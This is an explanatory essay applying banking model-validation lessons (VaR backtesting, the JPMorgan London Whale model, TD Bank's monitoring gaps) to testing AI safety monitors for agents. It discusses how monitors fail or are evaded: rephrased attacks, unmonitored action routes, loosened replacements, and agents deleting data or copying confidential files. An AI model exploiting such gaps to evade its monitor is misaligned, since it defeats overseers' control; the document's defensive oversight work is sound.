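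Kupiec's test is still weak on a year of data. According to figures that Campbell takes from Kupiec, it has about a 65% chance of catching a bank that reports a 97% VaR in place of a 99% VaR. Two years of data raise that chance to roughly 90%, but the bank may be relying on a bad model in the meantime. An operator whose agents change every few weeks has even less time to collect data, and can get more evidence only by labelling more cases per week.

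The count also doesn't show when the exceptions happened. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) developed a framework in which a good model must have the right number of exceptions, and those exceptions must be independent of each other. If an exception yesterday makes one today more likely, the model has been too slow to react to a change in the market.

Suppose a model has four exceptions in 250 days, all in a row. It is in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is 0.77, well below the cutoff of 3.84. Christoffersen's test compares the exception rate on days that follow an exception with the rate on days that don't. Here, exceptions occurred on three of the four days that followed an exception (75%) and on one of the 245 days that followed a day without one (0.4%). The likelihood ratio is about 23, far above the cutoff. Campbell suggests that four exceptions in a row may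 be a worse sign than eight spread evenly over time.

Clustering is just as informative about a monitor. Twenty misses in one afternoon probably mean that somebody has found a wording that gets past the monitor, whereas twenty spread over a year and many kinds of action look like an ordinary error rate.

### The exceptions of March 2020

In March 2020, during the Covid-19 market crash, exceptions clustered at many large banks. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. BNP Paribas had nine, more than in the whole global financial crisis, according to Risk.net's *BNP incurs nine VAR breaches in Q1*. ABN Amro had six, and its multiplier rose from 3 to 3.5, as the table prescribes. Its market-risk charge rose 57%, according to Risk.net's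 *Six VAR breaches at ABN Amro in Q1*. The higher multiplier alone would have raised the charge by only about 17%, and much of the rest presumably came from higher VaR estimates.

Supervisors decided not to apply the penalty in full. Without relief, the exceptions would have added $3.3 billion to US banks' capital requirements. US regulators first let banks cap their multipliers at their December 2019 values, and later removed every exception between March 6 and March 27. They kept the exceptions outside that window, which mostly came from month-end valuation adjustments or risks particular to one bank.

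European supervisors offset the penalty in other ways. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) let banks reduce a separate capital charge by the same amount. In the worked example in the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), a bank goes from four exceptions to seven, so its VaR-based requirement rises from 1,000 to 1,217 and the other charge falls from 400 to 183. This relief ended in September 2020. The PRA's *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020) then required banks to apply to exclude exceptions, and only those not caused by deficiencies in the model were eligible. The European Central Bank, or ECB (2020), lowered a different multiplier that its supervisors set by judgement.

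The supervisors were lenient for two reasons. Higher capital requirements during a crash might have led banks to cut lending and trading, which would have made the downturn worse. US regulators also thought the market was to blame rather than the models. Abboud and colleagues tested this by running standard VaR models on a simple mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best of them had six exceptions in the quarter, about the same as the banks' average on much more complicated portfolios.

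That result is only partial evidence that the models were sound. The best benchmark needed regular updating to get down to six, and the same model had nine with its 2019 settings. Abboud and colleagues cite research by Anderson and Mawhirter which found that the models of individual trading desks were slow to reflect new information during the crash. Christoffersen's test is meant to detect that kind of slowness. Banks also tend to set their VaR estimates cautiously, which may have kept their counts down.

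The argument about lending has no counterpart for AI monitors. An operator may still want to excuse many misses at once by arguing that the attack was new and any monitor would have failed. That might be fair to the developers, but the attack still works until somebody recalibrates the monitor. For a similar problem in banking, when an abrupt change in markets causes many exceptions at once, the 1996 framework suggests that supervisors might simply require the bank to update its model as quickly as it safely can.

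### What the later standard added

The Committee later rewrote its market-risk rules in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). Capital requirements now depend on expected shortfall, the average of losses beyond a given percentile, measured for stressed markets. Measuring it this way should make requirements less likely to jump in a crash. The new rules keep the VaR backtest and its zones, but the middle zone is now called "amber" and the multiplier ranges from 1.5 to 2.

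The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* adds tests of individual trading desks. A desk must switch from its internal model to a standard formula if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in twelve months. Testing each desk can reveal a bad model that would not show up in the bank-wide total. The equivalent for a monitor is to measure the miss rate separately for each type of action, such as file deletions, payments and outgoing messages.

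The standard also counts a day as an exception if the bank cannot produce a VaR or a profit figure for it. A validator could likewise count a harmful action as a miss if it went ahead because the monitor timed out. Otherwise an unreliable monitor can look better than it is.

Another new test, called profit and loss attribution, checks whether the risk model values the desk's positions roughly as the systems that calculate its reported profits do. A desk is in the green zone if, over 250 days, the rank correlation between the two sets of daily results is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. It fails outright if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. The test is meant to find risks that the model leaves out. For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent would be to compare the description the monitor reads for each action with what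 the agent's command did when it ran.

These tests apply only to banks that choose to use internal models, and some have decided against them. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS opted for the standard formula. Wilkes (2026), in *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*, found that risk managers expect a planned softening of the rules to return only a few desks to internal models. European regulators have also discussed changing the attribution test (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*). The backtests may have had little to do with the banks' choices. Still, when a desk's model fails, supervisors can move the desk to the standard formula. An operator needs a similar fallback, such as human approval, before it can credibly threaten to switch a monitor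 off.

### When failures are very rare

Banks have to estimate some failure rates that are well below a 1% exception rate. A portfolio of loans to strong companies may go for years without a default, but zero is too low an estimate of its default risk. Validators of AI monitors have the same problem whenever a monitor catches nearly everything in a small test.

The basic tool is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For $x$ failures in $n$ independent trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which $x$ or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end is the rate at which $x$ or more failures would have a 2.5% probability. One failure in 50 trials gives an interval from 0.05% to 10.6%. The textbook approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate, would put the lower end below zero.

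With no failures at all, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a VaR model has no exceptions in 250 days, the upper bound on its exception rate is 1.2%, so even that record doesn't establish at this confidence level that the true rate is 1% or less. A monitor that caught 52 out of 52 harmful actions, the number of real examples in Anthropic's main test, could still have a miss rate of 5.6%.

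The rule also shows how many cases a test needs. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, a validator needs 299 harmful cases if the monitor misses none, 473 if it misses one and 628 if it misses two. The validator should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good will overstate the evidence.

All of these figures assume independent trials, but the cases in a monitor's test set are often not independent. Suppose 300 cases are 30 attacks reworded ten times each, and the monitor gives the same verdict on every rewording of an attack. The validator then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

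Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche devised a method for loan portfolios with few or no defaults. Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in its best credit grade, 400 in the middle grade and 300 in the worst, and nobody has defaulted. Applied to each grade separately, the rule of three gives the best grade an upper bound of 3% on its default rate and the worst grade a bound of only 1%, though the best grade should be the safer one. Pluto and Tasche fix this by assuming that the bank has ranked the grades correctly. If the best grade's default rate were above some value, the other two grades' rates would be too, so all 800 borrowers are evidence about the best grade, and its bound falls to 0.37%. The middle grade's bound is 0.43%, based on the 700 borrowers in the middle and worst grades. The worst grade's bound is 0.99%, based only on its own 300.

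A validator could rank harmful actions by how hard they are to detect and pool the results in the same way. With no misses on 300 plainly destructive commands, 200 data leaks and 100 disguised attacks, the upper bounds on the miss rates would be about 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The first two bounds are reliable only if the ranking is right. Banks can check their credit grades against decades of defaults, but a validator's ranking is less certain because a monitor may miss an "easy" command that contains an odd file name. The bound on the hardest group is safer because it doesn't depend on the ranking, and it is probably also the one an attacker cares about.

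### Outcomes seen only for flagged cases

A bank learns its profit or loss every day, whether or not its risk model predicted trouble, so it can count all of the model's failures. Most of its testing method depends on that complete count. An AI monitor's operator, who learns whether the monitor was right mainly for the actions it flagged, doesn't have a complete count. This is called the selective labels problem.

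In the earlier example of one million actions, reviewers who check every block will find 80 correct ones. Their records would be the same whether the monitor missed 0, 20 or 320 attacks, which would be a miss rate of 0%, 20% or 80%. Similarly, if the number of correct blocks falls from 80 one month to 40 the next, there may have been half as many attacks, or the miss rate may have risen from 20% to 60%.

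Checking a small random sample of allowed actions puts only a loose limit on a monitor's miss rate. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of allowed actions that are bad. If the monitor allowed 995,000 actions, that could still mean about 1,000 misses, and with only 80 catches the miss rate could be as high as 93%.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answers. They play a role similar to that of the hypothetical profit and loss. Replaying a fixed set every month separates changes in the monitor from changes in the traffic, and gives a complete count to which Kupiec's test and the exact intervals apply. However, the count only covers attacks that the testers thought of, whereas a bank's backtest includes its worst trading day even if nobody at the bank had imagined it.

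A trading loss also needs much less interpretation than a harmful action does. Banks argue about valuations, as the month-end adjustments of March 2020 illustrate, but two accountants usually agree on whether a bank lost more than $10 million. Reviewers agree less often on whether an agent's action was harmful, as the case of the deleted branches showed.

The closer parallel in banking is the search for money laundering. Investigators look into the payments a bank's software flags, but the bank seldom learns of the criminal payments the software missed.

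## JPMorgan's VaR model and the losses of 2012

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. For about fifteen weeks that year, the bank measured the portfolio's risk with a new VaR model that roughly halved the reported figure. The old model had restricted one office's risk-taking, and a trader in that office had commissioned the new one.

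Two reports describe what happened. A task force of the bank's own managers published one in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much longer one that March. They largely agree about the events. The task force describes a poorly built model and a careless review, while the subcommittee places the model within a wider pattern of the office's staff attacking whatever risk measure constrained them. In the *Form 8-K* (2013) announcing the task force's report, JPMorgan Chase acknowledged that regulators might focus on other facts and reach other conclusions.

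### From the breach to the withdrawal

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held positions so large that they moved market prices, and rivals called one of the traders, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale". The bank set VaR limits for both the CIO and the whole firm, and the firm-wide limit was a 95% VaR of $125 million.

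In mid-January 2012 the CIO's positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, agreed to raise the limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They expected the breach to end soon because the CIO had nearly finished a new model. Staff estimated that the model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, to $57 million.

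Work on the CIO's new model began in 2011, before the January breach, partly because new capital rules were coming. The trader who ordered the model thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and the task force found that the model's developer and the CIO's risk staff agreed with him. But the developer reported to that trader, who emailed him on January 23 telling him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to passages of the task force's report quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

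A week later, on January 30, the bank's Model Review Group allowed the CIO to use the new model, starting with the figures for January 27. The group formally approved the model on February 1. The office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, and the bank was back within its limit.

The traders then added to their positions. The portfolio's net notional value, the face amount of the debt the contracts covered, grew from about $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. On March 23 the head of the CIO ordered the traders to stop. On April 13 the bank told investors that the office's average VaR in the first quarter had been $67 million. On May 10 it replaced the new model with the old one and corrected the average to $129 million.

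It is harder to say how much of the loss the model caused. *JPMorgan switches risk model again after whale loss*, an April 2013 news report reposted by the campaign group Better Markets, describes the new formula as having "fueled" the loss. The formula did remove a breach that had reached the chief executive. But the bank had already responded to that breach by raising the limit, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. Few of them led anyone to make the traders cut their positions, so a correct VaR might only have led to another exemption.

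In early March, another of the bank's models, a measure designed for capital requirements called the comprehensive risk measure, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the CIO wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The figure was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, since the measure estimates an extreme case and not the most likely result. Still, the two models produced enormously different results for the same portfolio, and the staff questioned only the unwelcome one. Under SR 11-7, such a large difference should have led them to investigate both models.

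### What was wrong with the model

The best-known defect was an error in a spreadsheet formula. To estimate how much the portfolio might lose in a day, the model needed to know how much its inputs typically moved. One input was the hazard rate, an estimate of how likely a company is to default in a given period. The developer meant to divide each change in the rate by the average of the old and new rates:

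$$r = \frac{h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}}{(h_{\text{new}} + h_{\text{old}})/2}$$

The spreadsheet divided the difference between the old and new hazard rates by their sum instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a hazard rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct relative change was 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 4.8%. Volatility is the standard deviation of these changes, so halving each change also halves the volatility and, for a simple position whose VaR is proportional to volatility, the VaR.

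The reported VaR also fell by half, but the two reports don't show how much of that fall came from this error. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every instrument, and it thought that a similar error in the model's correlation estimates would have offset part of the effect. The CIO also expected the new method itself to reduce VaR by a large amount.

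The way staff ran the model made such errors likely. They copied and pasted data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and they often changed formulas and code without adequate controls. The developer had never built a VaR model, and the task force found that he had asked for more support than he received.

The model the CIO ran also differed slightly from the one the reviewers thought they had approved. They believed it used Numerix, a vendor's pricing software, but for one step the CIO used West End, a program that the developer had written himself and the Model Review Group had never examined. An operator of an AI monitor could easily make the same mistake by validating one set of instructions and deploying a slightly different one.

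Halving VaR is a large error. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed half of the true 95% VaR on about 20% of days instead of 5%. Over 60 trading days, a correct model has about a 1% chance of eight or more exceptions, while a model that reports half the true VaR has about a 94% chance. Supervisors' backtests can take years to catch a model that slightly understates risk, but three months of good data would probably have exposed this one.

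Checking the VaR against actual losses would have required reliable loss figures. The bank later restated its results for the first quarter of 2012, cutting net income by $459 million, because it no longer trusted the values that traders had put on their positions. Anyone who made the comparison at the time would have relied on figures from the traders under scrutiny. An operator has a similar problem if it asks an AI agent's users to label which of the monitor's blocks were mistaken, since a user who wanted the action to go ahead has a reason to call the block wrong.

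### What was wrong with the review

Somebody may have introduced the formula error after the Model Review Group approved the model, in which case the reviewers didn't miss it. But they knew about the manual process that allowed the error, and had noted that it was "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They approved the model anyway, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation at about the time of approval.

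The task force found that the group had no basis for believing the CIO could automate so quickly. Neither the group nor the CIO's risk staff later checked whether the automation had happened, and it had not. The condition therefore had no effect on how the bank used the model, though it made the approval look more careful. If the approval had been set to expire on a fixed date unless the CIO completed the work, it would have had to ask for more time.

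Reviewers also required only limited backtesting of the new model before approving it. A full comparison needed a record of the CIO's positions over the previous 264 trading days, and the CIO told the reviewers that it lacked the data. Neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk staff objected. The missing data was a good reason to delay the model or restrict its use, and the bank already had a working model that it could have kept using while it collected the data.

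The task force found some evidence that pressure from the CIO sped up the review, and thought it may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook operational flaws. The pressure could have affected their judgment even if they were honest. The CIO wanted a quick answer, the bank was over its limit, and nobody was pressing the reviewers equally hard to refuse approval.

An unsigned case study on the website Forensic Legibility argues that the bank tested whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that the office proposing the change would look less risky under it. That criticism is fair, but it overrates the bank's technical review. A better test would probably have caught the problems even if reviewers had ignored who asked for the model.

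Capital requirements give whole banks a similar incentive to understate risk, and the academic paper *Strategic under reporting of bank risk* points out that assumptions about volatility and correlation leave them considerable room to do so. The developer of a VaR model can choose these assumptions in good faith and still favour the lower figure each time. A reviewer therefore learns little from establishing that everyone was sincere.

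SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model, and the Model Review Group was separate from the CIO, in line with the guidance. But the reviewers lacked the data, and possibly the standing, for effective challenge. The case therefore gives some support to the agencies' decision in 2026 to put less weight on organisational structure, though it doesn't show that independence is unnecessary.

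### What supervisors found, and the penalties

On January 14, 2013, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued consent orders over the losses, which are formal agreements in which a bank commits to correcting its failings. The OCC's findings included weak risk management, unreliable valuation controls and inadequate control of trading models.

In September 2013, the OCC fined JPMorgan $300 million, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $200 million each, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined it about $220 million. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, added $100 million in October, which brought the total to just over $1 billion. The fines covered much more than the model, including weak internal controls, misleading disclosure and the trading itself, so they are a poor measure of what a bad validation costs.

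JPMorgan Chase replaced the CIO's senior managers and reclaimed as much pay as its powers allowed from those most directly involved. Its board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, from $23 million to $11.5 million. The task force concluded that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", the finance magazine CFO reported.

Supervisors also missed warnings. The subcommittee criticised the OCC for failing to investigate repeated breaches that appeared in JPMorgan's routine reports. Federal Reserve OIG (2014), a report by the central bank's internal watchdog, found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had planned examinations of the CIO but not carried them out.

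The subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to report any new risk model that materially lowers measured risk, and that regulators investigate such changes for signs of manipulation. This rule is useful because it applies when measured risk falls, and a regulator can notice that a model's output has fallen by half without understanding the model or suspecting its developers.

In April 2013, after the scandal, JPMorgan disclosed another VaR formula for the portfolio, at least the fourth since January 2012, according to Better Markets. The bank said it wanted consistency with similar products and that the effect on average VaR was insignificant. Such a change may be reasonable, but each new version interrupts the performance record unless the bank runs both the old and new versions on the same days.

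### Replacing a monitor that is in its users' way

An operator of an AI monitor will often face a complaint like the CIO's. Users say the monitor blocks too much, and the developers offer a replacement that blocks less. The operator then has to decide who checks the replacement, what data they use and who can reject it.

The people who asked for the change can contribute evidence, but they shouldn't choose the test cases or do the labelling alone. The most informative data are the actions on which the two monitors disagree, especially those the old monitor blocks and the new one would allow. In the earlier example of one million actions, the monitor blocked about 5,080, of which 80 were harmful. If the replacement blocks only half of those and no others, and is no better at telling good actions from bad, about 40 of the 2,540 newly allowed actions will be harmful, and the miss rate will rise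 from 20% to 60%.

The number of blocks could have fallen this much even if the replacement had removed only mistaken ones. Independent reviewers could check by labelling a random sample of the 2,540. If they read 500 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on the harmful share, or roughly 15 extra misses. At two minutes each, the 500 would take about 17 hours to review. JPMorgan's reviewers lacked the historical data for a proper comparison, but an operator can usually generate the data for one by running the two monitors in parallel on live traffic.

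This comparison can't reveal attacks that both monitors miss, so reviewers also need planted test cases. They should run these cases on the exact version of the monitor that will go live, including its instructions, threshold and any software that prepares its inputs.

The power to reject a model also needs protection. After the losses, a committee of JPMorgan Chase's board recommended requiring the board's risk committee to approve the hiring or dismissal of the chief risk officer. It also asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers responded when the bank exceeded a significant limit. An AI developer could similarly prevent a product manager from overruling or removing the person who rejects a monitor. That person also needs an acceptable alternative to approving a new monitor, such as keeping the old one, perhaps with quick human review of the blocks that disrupt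 users most. Without such an alternative, the developer will probably choose an untested monitor over a broken product.

The comparison with JPMorgan is weak in several places, most of all because complaints about a monitor can often be proved right. The traders could only argue that their VaR was too high, whereas a user can show that the monitor blocked a harmless command. In the example above, about 98% of blocks are mistaken. A developer that treated every request to loosen a monitor as an attempt to evade it would keep a bad monitor for too long.

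Users of an AI agent may also have better incentives than the traders did. A programmer whose own files are at risk has good reason to want destructive commands blocked. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, such as when an agent leaks a customer's data.

A VaR limit also differs from a monitor that blocks actions, because the CIO's breach did not automatically stop any trades. Managers had to decide how to respond. A replacement monitor with a higher miss rate immediately lets more harmful actions through, without a manager reviewing them. The bank's losses became impossible to hide within months, but an operator may never find out that a loosened monitor let an agent copy confidential files.

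## TD Bank's transaction monitoring, 2014 to 2024

TD Bank is the tenth-largest bank in the United States and a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion. In October 2024 it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Most of the bank's transactions never reached its monitoring software, whereas JPMorgan's VaR model produced wrong figures for positions that were included in its data.

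The fullest accounts are the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* and the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. TD admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's statement as part of its plea, but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond those facts.

### How a transaction becomes a report

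A large bank cannot have people read every transaction, so software checks them against rules called scenarios. Each scenario describes a pattern with a threshold, such as a business depositing more than a certain amount of cash within a week. A match raises an alert, which an analyst either closes or passes on for investigation. Some investigations end in a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, and the bank may also close the customer's account.

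Transaction monitoring is the closest thing in banking to an anomaly detector that watches AI agents. But TD's scenarios were written rules and, unlike many anomaly detectors, did not compare a customer's behaviour with that customer's past behaviour.

The software also only raised alerts, so customers could keep moving money until the bank closed their accounts. From 2018 to 2021, the bank took nearly four months on average to close an account after staff had asked for the closure, and customers moved $5.16 billion through those accounts in the meantime, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024). An operator whose AI monitor only raises alerts should measure the same delay between a request to act and the action.

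### The transactions that never reached the software

TD installed the software in 2008 with its vendor's standard scenarios. From about 2011, the software did not monitor domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most US payroll deposits and automatic bill payments. It also left out most checks, transfers between TD accounts and many other types of transaction. Between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, it did not monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

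These figures imply that the software checked about 1.3 billion transactions, worth about $6.4 trillion. Checked transactions averaged about $5,000 and unchecked ones about $1,250. Some of the exclusions may have been reasonable, since US law calls for monitoring in proportion to risk and few salary payments are money laundering. The Department of Justice describes the unmonitored transactions as a mix of lower and higher risk. The 92% figure therefore measures how many transactions went unchecked, not how much money laundering the software missed.

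The bank's main failing was having no current reason for what it left out of monitoring. It never systematically reviewed the exclusions after 2008. In 2012 its staff raised the risk rating of domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them, and proposed new scenarios, but an executive rejected the proposal. When a regulator later identified the gap, TD replied that it had historically rated these payments as low risk, but it subsequently found no documents to support this.

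Criminals used the gaps. One network deposited over $122 million in cash into a single account and quickly moved about $120 million of it to other TD accounts. None of these transfers raised an alert, because the scenarios for fast-moving money ignored transfers within the bank. Another launderer, Da Ying Sze, whose network moved about $474 million through TD, had tried numerous banks and said that TD's policies were by far the most permissive. A weakness that criminals can discover will attract more of them, so a gap that was harmless when the bank last assessed it may later become harmful.

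### Monitoring that existed only on paper

Some transactions reached the software but had almost no chance of raising an alert. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, in April 2017. In August 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which flagged roughly $10,000 coming in or $9,000 going out within five days. Personal Zelle activity was limited to $10,000 over 30 days, so a customer could only trigger an alert by using nearly the whole 30-day limit in five days.

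Customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions, worth over $75 billion, between 2017 and 2023. In July 2021 the bank's executives told the OCC, its main federal supervisor, that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but an examiner would have learned more by asking how many alerts the scenarios produced per million Zelle payments.

In about 2011 TD also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them. Like the conditions on JPMorgan's approval, this temporary measure had no expiry date, and the scenarios stayed off until late 2022. The Department of Justice calculates that one of them would have raised about 161 alerts on the $122 million account and another 271 on business accounts that Sze controlled.

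TD's records of its coverage were also wrong. A 2017 assessment correctly noted that the bank had no active monitoring of domestic ACH payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the software received only the small international portion. FinCEN says the error persisted because the bank did not map or test which types of transaction the software covered. Bad data caused another gap. In June 2023, about 7% of outgoing international wires listed "US" as their destination country, so the monitoring scenarios for high-risk countries could not work on them. The bank believed the fault could be ten years old.

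### A flat budget and a decade of warnings

According to the Department of Justice, TD added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022 and removed at least nine. FinCEN counts 12 new ones between 2013 and 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the Department's 2014 start date. The two agencies agree about the later years. Staff proposed six new scenarios between 2017 and 2021, and the bank implemented none of them in that time.

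Money was a large part of the reason. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget level from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose by about 26%. An analyst has to review every alert, and in 2018 the bank had a backlog of over 70,000. Managers therefore preferred changes that reduced the number of alerts. When they reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, they approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Adding every high-risk country to the scenarios for cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%.

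The head of the programme blamed old technology, which was part of the problem. TD paused changes to its scenarios during a software upgrade that it expected to finish in October 2017 but completed in December 2019. It paused them again while it prepared to move to another vendor's system, which only began to go live in August 2024. But FinCEN attributes the delays largely to underinvestment, and the bank put no effective manual checks in place while it waited. Pausing changes is sensible for a few weeks of migration, but an AI developer that expects a better monitor next quarter could easily let the pause last much longer.

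Employees, internal auditors and the OCC all pointed out gaps in the bank's monitoring. Employees asked for monitoring of domestic ACH payments or checks in 2012, 2019 and 2020. In 2013 the OCC told the bank it needed a procedure for developing new scenarios, and internal auditors found in 2020 that it still had none. In October 2021 a manager described the bank to a colleague as an "easy target" for criminals. Late that year managers put the Zelle project on hold and said new scenarios were "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. The auditors and many of the employees had the expertise for effective challenge but lacked the power to make the bank spend money.

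The most useful warnings came from branch staff, who could see Sze depositing huge sums in cash and filed internal reports about his network without relying on the monitoring software. The team that handled these reports was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager let it tell branches to stop reporting the same customers unless their activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the deposits. The equivalent for an AI monitor is an incident report from somebody who saw what an agent did. An operator that discourages repeat reports loses one of its few independent sources of information about what the monitor misses.

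### Sampling on either side of the threshold

Banks use two standard tests to check whether a scenario's threshold is in the right place. Analysts sample alerts just above the threshold to see whether they are useful (above-the-line testing), and sample activity just below it to estimate what the scenario misses (below-the-line testing).

Suppose a scenario alerts when a business deposits more than $50,000 in cash in a week. Analysts review 200 alerts between $50,000 and $60,000 and find only one that deserves a report, so raising the threshold to $60,000 would save a lot of work and miss few cases worth reporting. They also review a random 200 of the year's 4,000 cases between $40,000 and $50,000, none of which triggered an alert, and find six that the bank should have reported. That suggests the bank missed about 120 cases in this band, with a 95% interval from about 45 to 255. The bank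 can then decide whether finding them is worth reading 4,000 more alerts.

If a bank tests only above an alert threshold, its results can justify raising the threshold but not lowering it. In the earlier years FinCEN examined, TD's testing focused on reducing false positives, and a 2015 validation found its methods statistically inadequate. In 2018 a senior compliance officer told an internal committee that TD did extensive testing below each threshold, unlike another bank that prosecutors had just penalised for stopping. By then TD had also effectively stopped, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

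The method is easy to apply to an AI monitor that returns a score. Reviewers can read allowed actions that scored just under the threshold. Misses are likely to be more common there than in allowed traffic as a whole, so reviewers can find them with much less reading than if they sampled allowed actions at random. Some random sampling is still necessary because this method won't find harmful actions that the monitor scored as perfectly safe, just as a sample of deposits above $40,000 won't find a launderer who deposits $9,000 at a time.

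Neither test can find activity that never reaches the monitor. Both draw their samples from records the software has already examined, and a check that it never received is not just below any threshold. If $c$ is the share of harmful activity that reaches the monitor and $m$ is the miss rate on that activity, then

$$\text{share of harmful activity detected} = c\,(1-m)$$

Threshold tests help to estimate $m$ but give no information about $c$, because they measure accuracy only on the traffic that a monitor checks. Perfect scenarios would have detected 8% of harmful transactions at TD if these had been spread evenly over all transactions, and 26% if harm had been proportional to transaction value.

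A launderer usually makes several kinds of transaction, and an alert on one can expose the rest. TD eventually reported about 70% of the suspicious activity by Sze's network, though often late and without naming him. An AI agent's harmful task may also take several steps, and the monitor then needs to catch only one of them. But a single unmonitored command can delete a database, so an operator shouldn't count on a harmful task having other steps to catch.

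### Counting what should have arrived

If a sample of 300 unmonitored transactions at TD had contained nothing suspicious, by the rule of three there could still have been as many as 146 million suspicious ones, so reconciliation is a better place to start. In reconciliation, the bank counts each type of transaction in the complete ledger from the systems that carry them out, then compares the counts with what the monitoring software received. Nobody has to judge whether a transaction is suspicious. TD did part of this in 2023, when it compared its old software with the replacement. One presentation gave the increase in coverage as $220 billion of transactions a month, or 123%. Executives saw at least four such comparisons between August 2023 and February 2024, but according to FinCEN they neither told regulators nor added temporary controls.

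For an AI agent, the ledger would be the logs of the computers and services it acts on, such as the operating system or the mail server. The monitor's own log can't reveal missed actions, because it lists only what the monitor received. The operator can also send a harmless, labelled test action through every route open to the agent and check that each one reaches the monitor. Some gaps will be deliberate, such as the file edits that skip a coding agent's classifier, and each of these needs a written reason and a review date.

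New York State's Part 504 rule has required checks of this kind since January 2017. It covers state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, and some other businesses such as money transmitters. These institutions must identify every source of relevant data, check that the data is accurate, and make sure all of it reaches the monitoring system. They must also test the system end to end, before and after it goes live, including how it codes transactions and whether its scenarios and thresholds suit the institution's risks. By April 15 each year, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance to the state's Department of Financial Services.

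TD Bank has a federal charter, so the rule did not apply to it, but the rule's data requirements are aimed at the kind of gap the bank had. The certificate alone might have achieved less, because an officer who trusted the bank's mistaken coverage assessments could have signed in good faith. New York's 2015 draft would also have banned institutions from changing their monitoring because they lacked the staff to review alerts. The final version dropped the ban and requires institutions to document any area that needs material improvement and how they plan to fix it. The ban would have been awkward to apply, since every threshold is partly a decision about workload, but TD's treatment of high-risk countries shows why the state considered it.

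### The penalties and the repairs

TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, $1.3 billion to FinCEN and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. An OCC *Consent Order* (2024) imposed a $450 million penalty. The agencies credited some of these payments against each other, so the total was about $3.1 billion, the figure reported in ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024).

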